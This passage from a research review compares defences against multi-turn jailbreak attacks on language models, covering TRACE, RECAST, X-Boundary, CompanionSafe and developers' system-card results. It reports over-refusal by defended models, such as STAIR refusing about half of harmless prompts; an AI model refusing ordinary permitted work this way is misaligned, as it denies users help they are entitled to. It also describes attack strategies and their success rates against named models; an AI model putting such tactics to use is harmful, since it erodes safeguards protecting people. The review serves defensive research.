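2. It makes the strongest case that the user means well and the strongest case that the user is attacking it, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
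3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It chooses an action. A score of 1 or 2 means answering in full, 3 means giving limited help, and 4 or 5 means declining.

The two plausibility ratings are independent, so both can be high when the evidence is ambiguous. The risk score should be at least 4, rather than 3, if a natural, helpful answer to the latest message would itself be harmful. In Martin's case, the request at turn 3 for sharper jokes without compliments might score 3, because the model could suggest ways to make a roast funnier without making it crueller. At turn 4, a helpful answer would be the bullying message, so the score should be at least 4.

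The training data contained 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 on sensitive but harmless subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments. On a sample of 200 conversation histories, its choices of action agreed fairly closely with those of two human annotators (weighted kappa of 0.81 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed more closely with each other (0.92).

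Supervised training came first, followed by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model wrote eight responses to each history, and training made a response more or less likely according to

A = 0.3(J − J̄) + 0.5(B − B̄) + 0.2(C − C̄)

Here J rewards an accurate risk score, B rewards suitable behaviour, and C rewards a correct list of manipulation signs. Each bar marks the average over the eight responses, so A is positive when a response scores above average overall.

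J is 1 for the correct risk score, −0.2 for a score one point too high, −0.4 for one point too low, and −1 for any larger error. This slightly favours caution, but B penalises an unnecessary refusal as much as a harmful reply, so the model can't get a good reward by refusing everything doubtful.

### How much of the protection carried over

The attack conversations in the training data came from five of the seven attacks. Miah and colleagues left out Foot-in-the-Door and AMA to test whether the protection would extend to them. The table compares average success rates for the two groups of attacks, with the reduction from the original model in brackets.

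| Defence | Five attacks in TRACE's training data | Foot-in-the-Door and AMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 64.6% |
| Six existing defences, on average | 47.5% (−40%) | 34.6% (−46%) |
| STAIR | 35.2% (−55%) | 22.1% (−66%) |
| TRACE, supervised training only | 27.8% (−65%) | 32.1% (−50%) |
| TRACE in full | 12.5% (−84%) | 19.6% (−70%) |

TRACE cut the success rate by about 84% on the five attacks it trained on and by about 70% on the two held-out attacks. Reinforcement learning added about 20 percentage points to both reductions, so some of what the model learned in that stage generalized beyond the training attacks.

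The lower figure seems to reflect unfamiliarity, since the other defences on average stopped the two held-out attacks slightly better than the other five. STAIR offers the most telling comparison. The average attack success rate was 23 points lower against TRACE than against STAIR on the five familiar attacks, but only 2.5 points lower on the two held-out ones. Foot-in-the-Door succeeded against TRACE on five fewer of the 120 behaviours than against STAIR, and AMA on one fewer, which are small enough differences to be chance.

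Against new attacks, TRACE, which was trained on thousands of attack conversations, did about as well as STAIR, which was trained on none. But STAIR also refused 49% of the harmless prompts, while TRACE answered 93.0% of them in full.

The two held-out attacks also gave different results. TRACE lowered the success rate of Foot-in-the-Door by 75%, nearly matching the 77% reduction for X-Teaming, but lowered AMA's by only 60%. Training Qwen3 8B the same way gave reductions of 83% for Foot-in-the-Door and 39% for AMA. Foot-in-the-Door was less new to the model, because the list of manipulation signs includes gradual escalation, and the paper cites that attack to explain the entry. Qwen3 32B wrote the attackers' messages for both training and testing, so even the held-out attacks may have been familiar in style.

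Miah and colleagues also measured the attacker's effort per success, dividing the average effort per behaviour by the success rate. With TRACE, a successful Foot-in-the-Door attack took 6.5 times as much effort as it did against the undefended model, and a successful AMA attack took 3.1 times as much. The figures for STAIR were 5.3 and 2.9 times. TRACE's figure for ICON was 122 times, but this is much less certain because it rests on two successes in 120. The supervised version allowed three successes, and its figure was 83 times.

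A further test used AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that sends single prompts. Within three attempts, its success rate was 67.5% against the original Llama model and 11.7% against the TRACE version. Within ten attempts, the rates were 90.8% and 38.3%. So training on conversations also helped against single-prompt attacks, but it helped less when the attacker had more attempts.

Two held-out attacks are too few to establish a general rate of transfer. A stronger test would train seven versions of the model, each with a different attack left out, and compare how well each attack works against versions trained with and without it. All seven attacks were also in English and used only text, so the results don't show whether the protection would hold in other languages or in conversations that involve images or tools.

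Protection can transfer almost completely between attacks in an easier setting. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another. After training on plain harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, and adding two kinds of jailbreak to the training data raised this only to 96.58%. Those jailbreaks add a template or a string of text to a harmful request, so the request may still be recognisable, whereas a conversation like Martin's may never state the goal.

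### A monitor that forecasts unsafe replies

A second comparison of seen and unseen attacks concerns a separate monitor instead of a retrained chat model. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, present RECAST, which estimates how soon a conversation will produce an unsafe reply. If π_t(h) is the estimated probability that the first unsafe reply will come exactly h turns after turn t, the risk is

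R_t = π_t(1) + π_t(2) + π_t(3)

The system ends the conversation once R_t passes a threshold. The researchers trained the monitor on 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful, including some from ActorAttack and Red Queen but none from ICON or X-Teaming. They then ran all four attacks on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The table gives average success rates over the three models and includes THRD, an existing defence that uses the conversation history but needs no training.

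| Defence | ActorAttack and Red Queen (seen) | ICON and X-Teaming (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 80.8% |
| RECAST | 36.6% | 55.3% |
| THRD | 40.6% | 50.9% |

Lin and colleagues report relative reductions of 41.2% on seen attacks and 31.6% on unseen ones. In percentage points, the reductions are almost the same (25.6 and 25.5), because the unseen attacks started from a higher rate. Whichever measure is used, RECAST did better than THRD on the attacks it had trained on and worse on the others. As with TRACE and STAIR, training helped mainly on familiar attacks.

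The monitor protected against live attacks less well than its forecasting scores suggested. In a separate test, it warned before the first unsafe reply in 88.3% of harmful conversations, on average 2.4 turns ahead. If the live attacks had been equally easy to foresee, far fewer of them would have succeeded.

### Adding data from a single attack

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training data, because each defence also used its own method. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer by training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with circuit breakers, first on single-turn data alone and then with extra data from ActorAttack. They used Red Queen and Crescendo only for testing. The table shows averages over the three models.

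| Training | ActorAttack | Red Queen | Crescendo | PHTest prompts refused | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 68.2% | 38.0% | 45.3% | 10.8% | 7.6% |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 48.5% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% | 16.7% |
| ActorAttack data added | 15.7% | 5.8% | 11.3% | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| Borderline harmless examples also added | 14.7% | 12.5% | 13.3% | 33.0% | 22.5% |
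| X-Boundary (separation loss also added) | 16.7% | 7.3% | 13.3% | 23.3% | 12.7% |

Adding the ActorAttack data lowered the success rate of ActorAttack by 68%, of Red Queen by 61% and of Crescendo by 50%. This is good evidence that data from one attack can protect against others. The Crescendo rates are less precise, since every rate for an individual model is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that each model was tested only 50 times.

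However, the refusal rate on harmless PHTest prompts rose from 21.2% to 48.6%, so some of the protection may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

The last two rows show that this doesn't explain the whole improvement. Lu and colleagues first added harmless questions on sensitive subjects, with helpful answers. These reduced over-refusal, but on Mistral 7B they also raised Red Queen's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%, while ActorAttack's fell from 15.0% to 13.5%. The protection against Red Queen, which was not in the training data, was apparently easier to undo.

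The researchers then added a separation loss,

max(0, cos(r_new(refusal), r_old(harmless)))

where r_new(refusal) is the trained model's representation of a refusal to a harmful request, and r_old(harmless) is the original model's representation of a borderline harmless question and its answer. Reducing the loss moves the two towards a right angle, so that the model is less likely to treat a borderline question as something to refuse. With this change, over-refusal on PHTest came close to its level with single-turn data alone, yet Red Queen and Crescendo still succeeded only about half as often. At a similar rate of over-refusal, then, a real benefit remained.

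It's less clear that the benefit came from the conversations themselves. Lu and colleagues ran the ActorAttack conversations against another model to collect harmful answers. According to the paper's appendix, they then paired these answers with single-turn versions of the requests for circuit-breaker training. If so, the training data included the kinds of answers that conversations produce, but not the conversations that led to them. This would fit the claim that single prompts can teach a model much of what it needs if the training method uses them well.

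### Over-refusal as the price of coverage

In the comparison by Miah and colleagues, both models trained on conversations became less willing to answer harmless prompts. X-Guard answered 83.3% of the PHTest prompts and Red-Queen-Guard 71.1%, compared with 93.2% for the original model. STAIR answered only 44.1%, but multi-turn data can't be the cause, because STAIR was trained without any. It seems to have judged requests by their surface, both when it refused harmless ones and when it accepted a harmful one. It refused to say where to "score decent sushi for free" and declined to suggest a melody for an erotic film, but it accepted a harmful request that came as part of a film script, on the grounds that the script was fictional.

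*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes such mistakes to models learning, during safety training, to associate certain features of harmful requests with refusing. The closer a harmless request is in meaning to one of these triggers, the more likely the model is to refuse it. Training on attack conversations can make this worse because most of their messages look innocent. A model that learns to refuse after Martin's four turns might also refuse anyone who asks for help with an office roast.

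Adding harmless examples that resemble the attacks can reduce over-refusal, but these examples also fail to cover some kinds of prompt. *X-Boundary* drew its borderline examples from the same source as OR-Bench, one of its over-refusal tests, and on Qwen2.5 7B they cut refusals on that test from 34.0% to 6.3%. On the handwritten XSTest, refusals fell only from 20.4% to 18.0%, and on another handwritten set they rose slightly. Adding more examples did not solve the problem, because without the separation loss, 500 of them removed almost all of the protection against multi-turn attacks.

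TRACE shows that further training can reverse the increase in needless refusals. After supervised training, the model answered 85.8% of the PHTest prompts. After reinforcement learning, it answered 93.0%, almost exactly as many as the original model, while attacks succeeded half as often as before. The reinforcement learning stage introduced both the penalty for needless refusals and the 600 sensitive but harmless conversations, so we can't tell which contributed more.

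### Marking where a conversation goes wrong

Better labels can also reduce false alarms. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, trained a guardrail model to detect harmful behaviour by AI companions, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. For each unsafe conversation, they found the companion's first offending reply, at turn t*, and made two training examples:

safe example = conversation up to turn t* − 1

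unsafe example = conversation up to turn t*

They discarded everything after t*. If the chatbot's first offending reply to Martin's colleague came at turn 3, the first two turns would form a safe example, the first three would form an unsafe one, and they would discard turn 4. The two examples differ by a single exchange, so the guardrail can't rely on the topic and has to learn what changed at turn 3.

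Compared with training on the same number of whole-conversation examples, marking the first offending turn cut the guardrail's false alarm rate from 45.90% to 27.05%. The published scores imply that the guardrail also caught fewer unsafe replies, about 74% instead of 80%. Overall accuracy still rose by 3.26 percentage points, but a guardrail that flags more than a quarter of safe replies would interrupt many ordinary conversations.

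This guardrail also did worse on conversations from other sources. Its F1 score for detecting unsafe replies was 77.5 on conversations made in the same way as its training data, but 59.3 and 42.0 on two collections of real companion conversations. The share of unsafe examples differed between these tests, which affects F1, so poor transfer may explain only part of the drop. On the collection where its F1 was 42.0, its accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 69.8% for labelling every conversation safe.

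### Harmless conversations that resemble attacks

Miah and colleagues argue that over-refusal is especially serious in multi-turn dialogue, but both of their over-refusal tests, PHTest and XSTest, consist of single prompts. They report that TRACE almost never detected signs of manipulation in harmless conversations, whereas in attacks the share of turns with at least one sign rose from 4% at turn 1 to 85% by turn 7. However, they don't say whether the harmless conversations touched on sensitive subjects, and conversations about everyday subjects such as holiday plans would be easy to tell from attacks.

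Lin and colleagues made a harder test by rewriting harmful conversations so that the user's aims became safe but the subject, vocabulary and length stayed much the same. For example, two users might both ask how car alarms fail, one to prevent theft and the other to commit it. RECAST wrongly flagged 12.3% of harmless conversations overall. The rate rose from 5.3% in conversations of up to three turns to 19.3% in those of eight or more, so users who have longer conversations are more likely to be interrupted by mistake.

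A mistaken refusal matters less if the user can correct it. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulated 5,970 conversations in which a user asked something that sounded harmful and then explained a harmless purpose. Of 14 models, 13 ended up giving more information this way than when the user stated the purpose at the start. Conversations in which the model refused outright at the first turn ended up about as harmful as the others.

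But a model that accepts such explanations too readily is vulnerable to Red Queen, which supplies a false one. Training only on Red Queen conversations teaches the model to distrust users who explain themselves, while training only on honest explanations teaches it to trust them. Developers need both kinds of data, similar enough that the model has to consider what the user is asking for and not just the explanation.

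## Whether the gap persists in current commercial models

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models or commercial models that developers have since replaced. Large companies can spend far more on safety training and also put filters around their models. Evidence on how their models behave in conversations comes from outside tests and system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that developers publish with new models.

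### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) is a broad outside comparison from Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. The researchers tested 15 models from five developers that do not release the models' parameters. They gave each model the same 2,006 single prompts and also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, about 466 per model, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded for nine of the models.

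| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
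| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The other six models, four Claude models and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12.2% and 16.2%. If we treat the attacks as independent, the margin of error on the multi-turn rate is about four percentage points for GPT-5.4 and three for Claude Opus 4.5, so the increases for those two models are too large to be chance.

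Newer models have superseded all 15. The rates also don't describe finished products, because Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that products usually add. They took the success labels from Cisco's existing test pipeline without rechecking them, and they did not measure over-refusal. The targets of the multi-turn attacks ranged from murder to branded content and the model's hidden instructions, so a success did not always mean serious harm. Cisco also has a commercial interest in showing that companies need more protection than a model's developer provides.

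### What the reversals mean

All three Nova models resisted the multi-turn attacks better than the single-turn ones, by 26 to 35 points, so a conversation does not always make harmful requests harder to refuse. *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Ongoing Weaknesses Across Frontier AI Models* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an earlier Cisco study of open models had found the opposite pattern, with multi-turn success rates two to ten times as high as single-turn ones.

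They also show that a single-turn score can be misleading. Single-prompt attacks succeeded about 34% of the time against both Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, but multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against Nova and 88.3% against Grok.

Many of the single prompts were already jailbreaks that used techniques such as impersonation and paraphrase, and Cisco's team had deliberately included prompts with high success rates. They were not the multi-turn requests with the history removed. A model that is unusually weak against those techniques can have a negative gap however it handles conversations, so the Nova results don't show that conversation made the models safer.

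Comparing the gaps across models is more informative, because all 15 faced the same single prompts and the same kinds of multi-turn attack. If one set were just harder than the other, most of the gaps would have the same sign. They range from +55 to −35 points, so the models must have different weaknesses. The models may differ in how they handle conversation, or in how they handle particular subjects or tactics, which were not matched between the two sets.

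Repetition cannot explain the whole pattern either. Conley and Chang do not say how many turns each attack could take. If every goal were equally hard, about five to ten independent attempts at the single-prompt success rate would produce the multi-turn success rates against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. But under the same assumption, at least one of five attempts against Nova Lite would succeed 99% of the time, and the multi-turn attacks succeeded only 29% of the time. Some of the increase on the other models may still come from extra attempts, as the tests of GPT-5 under controlled budgets suggest.

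Gradual escalation in the style of Crescendo was the least successful of the five strategies Conley and Chang compared. It succeeded 20.0% of the time across all models, while role play succeeded 29.9% of the time. A user can set up a role play in one message, so its success in conversations is weak evidence that having multiple turns mattered. Within each strategy, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy.

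### The effect of reasoning before a reply

The cleanest comparison in the study is between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, the success rate was 10.17 percentage points lower for single-prompt attacks (a 30% relative drop) and 44.83 points lower for multi-turn attacks (a 51% relative drop).

Perhaps a model that reasons before answering is more likely to detect where a conversation is heading. TRACE, which trains a model to reason about a conversation's trajectory, also made multi-turn attacks less successful. But the Cisco result concerns one model, and Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative, not causal.

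The result makes it important to know which reasoning setting a developer tested. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs all its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because those account for the vast majority of use. If reasoning helps OpenAI's models as much as it seems to help Grok, those evaluations understate how well the models resist attacks at higher settings.

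### OpenAI's multi-turn tests

Developers now also test safety in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's safety tests for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included difficult examples based on real use, which OpenAI described as "highly multiturn".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test that is closer to a real attack. Attacking models converse with Astra over several turns and change strategy based on its answers. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts the attacker is allowed, so the score depends on n.

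If attempts were independent, a model with a 99% chance of resisting each one would resist all of them about 90% of the time with a budget of ten attempts, but only 37% of the time with a budget of 100. Many published comparisons confuse success per attempt with success per goal, and reporting results at several budgets avoids this.

Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on this test. OpenAI calls the result promising evidence that its robustness training generalises, because it had not used these attackers in training and they were quite different from the ones it had. Most of the academic studies lacked a held-out test of this kind. However, OpenAI built the test itself, and its account of the test does not make clear whether the attackers used in training held conversations or only sent single prompts.

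OpenAI also tested Astra on a fixed set of single-prompt jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker it had not used in training. This comparison with earlier models is less fair, because OpenAI had told the attackers to find prompts that worked on those models. The adaptive test avoids this problem because its attackers can adjust to each model.

These two tests cannot show how large the gap between single prompts and conversations is in Astra, because they use different attackers, budgets and scoring.

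OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models in the family, also includes multi-turn jailbreak tests. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 reports that both models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget. 鲍 adds that OpenAI trained them to use the conversation history to recognise risks that are hard to see in a single prompt. This suggests that OpenAI thinks models have to learn to use the history, but it does not show how many conversations the training data contained or what they looked like.

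The next release, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, was a partial setback. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, reports OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. That statement covers jailbreaks in general, so the regressions may or may not have been worse in multi-turn conversations, but they show that a newer model does not automatically keep the resistance of the one before it.

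### Harm that appears only in context

In jailbreak tests, the attacker starts with a goal. OpenAI also tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals a possible intention to do harm, but the conversation as a whole can. The model has to notice the signs and respond in a way that lowers the danger. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these test sets.

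The conversation about Martin has the same structure, but OpenAI's examples involve far more dangerous situations, where a needless refusal could also harm someone who needs help.

OpenAI reran these tests with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. This could help when a user splits a goal across separate chats, a problem that training on single conversations cannot fully address. It also means a model may respond differently to the same words from different people.

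OpenAI takes this idea further with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. It trained Astra to refuse them a broader range of requests that have both harmless and dangerous uses. This could reduce over-refusal for everyone else, because the model does not need to treat each doubtful question as though an attacker had asked it. However, the model will also refuse more harmless requests from people whom OpenAI flags by mistake.

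OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is more helpful on legitimate ones, so refusing more requests of every kind does not explain the overall improvement. However, OpenAI's comparison does not separately measure harmless conversations that resemble multi-turn attacks.

### Anthropic's multi-turn results

Anthropic reports separate results for single harmful requests, single harmless requests and multi-turn conversations, so readers can see when one improves while another gets worse.

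In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved about as well in multi-turn tests as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But in some conversations about harm reduction, its answers were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted, a weakness that a count of refusals would miss.

Anthropic also introduced a multi-turn test on election integrity, on which Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8. Overall, however, multi-turn behaviour changed little.

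In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. This fits Cisco's finding that single-turn safety is a poor guide to multi-turn safety.

Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its public chat service, improved how both models handled harmful requests. Opus 5 improved in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. A business that uses the same model through Anthropic's API without such instructions may therefore get weaker protection. Cisco tested models without these instructions, so its rates apply more to such a business than to ordinary chats on claude.ai.

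### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Neither company relies only on training the chat model. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without its production classifiers, which it expects to make attacks on the product much harder.

A conversation-level classifier reads the messages so far and the reply the chat model is writing, then estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the system might stop the reply, pass the request to another model or alert a human reviewer. Some of these classifiers are guardrail models, and others are probes like those in the follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*.

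Reading the whole conversation helps only if the classifier has learned what to look for. In Martin's case, it would have to connect the name at turn 2 with the request at turn 4. A developer can train the classifier to do this without changing the chat model, and can therefore also respond faster to a newly discovered attack.

The threshold determines how many attacks the classifier catches and how many harmless conversations it interrupts. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. More than 90% of its flags would be mistakes, even though it would classify about 99% of all conversations correctly.

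This is one reason to do something milder than refuse. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of approved users, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic warns in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, and reports that they take effect in less than 5% of sessions on average. False alarms must affect a smaller share, since that figure includes correct interventions. People who work in the affected fields probably trigger the safeguards much more often than average.

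Fable 5 also shows how developers can repair a classifier after an attack. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model's new safeguard blocked, in more than 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the model. This is strong protection against a known technique, but it does not show how the classifier would perform against an unfamiliar one. It therefore does not test the argument that every repair leaves another kind of input uncovered.

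Version 5.2, released in November, kept the two-name arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single underlying model, which Anthropic can offer to everyone as Fable because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic, then, does not rely on the model's refusals alone to prevent the most dangerous uses in those fields. Those safeguards presumably would not prevent the message to Martin, so protection against that kind of harm still depends mainly on the model's training and system prompt.

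External classifiers can hide a model's own failure to refuse. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, compares versions of the model with and without OpenAI's biological classifiers. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading screening, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests. Every version with full production safeguards refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests even without the classifiers.

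The same distinction applies to multi-turn attacks, although this test did not cover them. Testing the bare model, as Cisco did, can find a weakness that users of the product would never meet, while testing the finished product can miss a weakness in the model that would reappear if an attacker got past the classifier. Evaluators need to test the bare model to find out whether conversational training works, and the product to find out whether people can get harmful help.

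### Long conversations with ordinary users

A conversation can also go wrong without an attacker. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations with ordinary users, who may return to the same worries over many messages without trying to get past a refusal.

Long conversations are riskier partly because they contain more replies, just as repeated attempts help an attacker. If each reply had an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 200 replies would have an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. Safeguards that weaken during the conversation add to this risk by making each later reply more likely to be harmful.

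OpenAI has since changed how it tests these conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, it introduced simulations of extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance (dependence on the chatbot for support) and self-harm. Unlike a fixed script, a simulated user responds to what the model writes, so an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

The simulated users are realistic but adversarial, and OpenAI built the tests around cases its models handled badly, so the scores do not estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. They are more useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

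OpenAI's standard tests grade only the final reply, while these simulations grade every reply and report the share that comply with the company's policies. A good final reply is therefore less likely to hide a bad one earlier in the conversation. But the average can still hide rare failures. If each conversation has 50 replies, a score of 98% could mean that every conversation contained one unsafe reply, or that one conversation in 50 was unsafe throughout.

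An average also doesn't show whether safeguards weaken over time. A model that failed equally often at every turn could have the same score as one that was almost perfect at first and much worse after 40 turns. If OpenAI published the share of safe replies at each stage of the conversation, readers could tell the two apart. OpenAI could also place the same difficult message near the beginning of some simulated conversations and near the end of others. If the later replies were less safe, the message could not be the cause of the difference.
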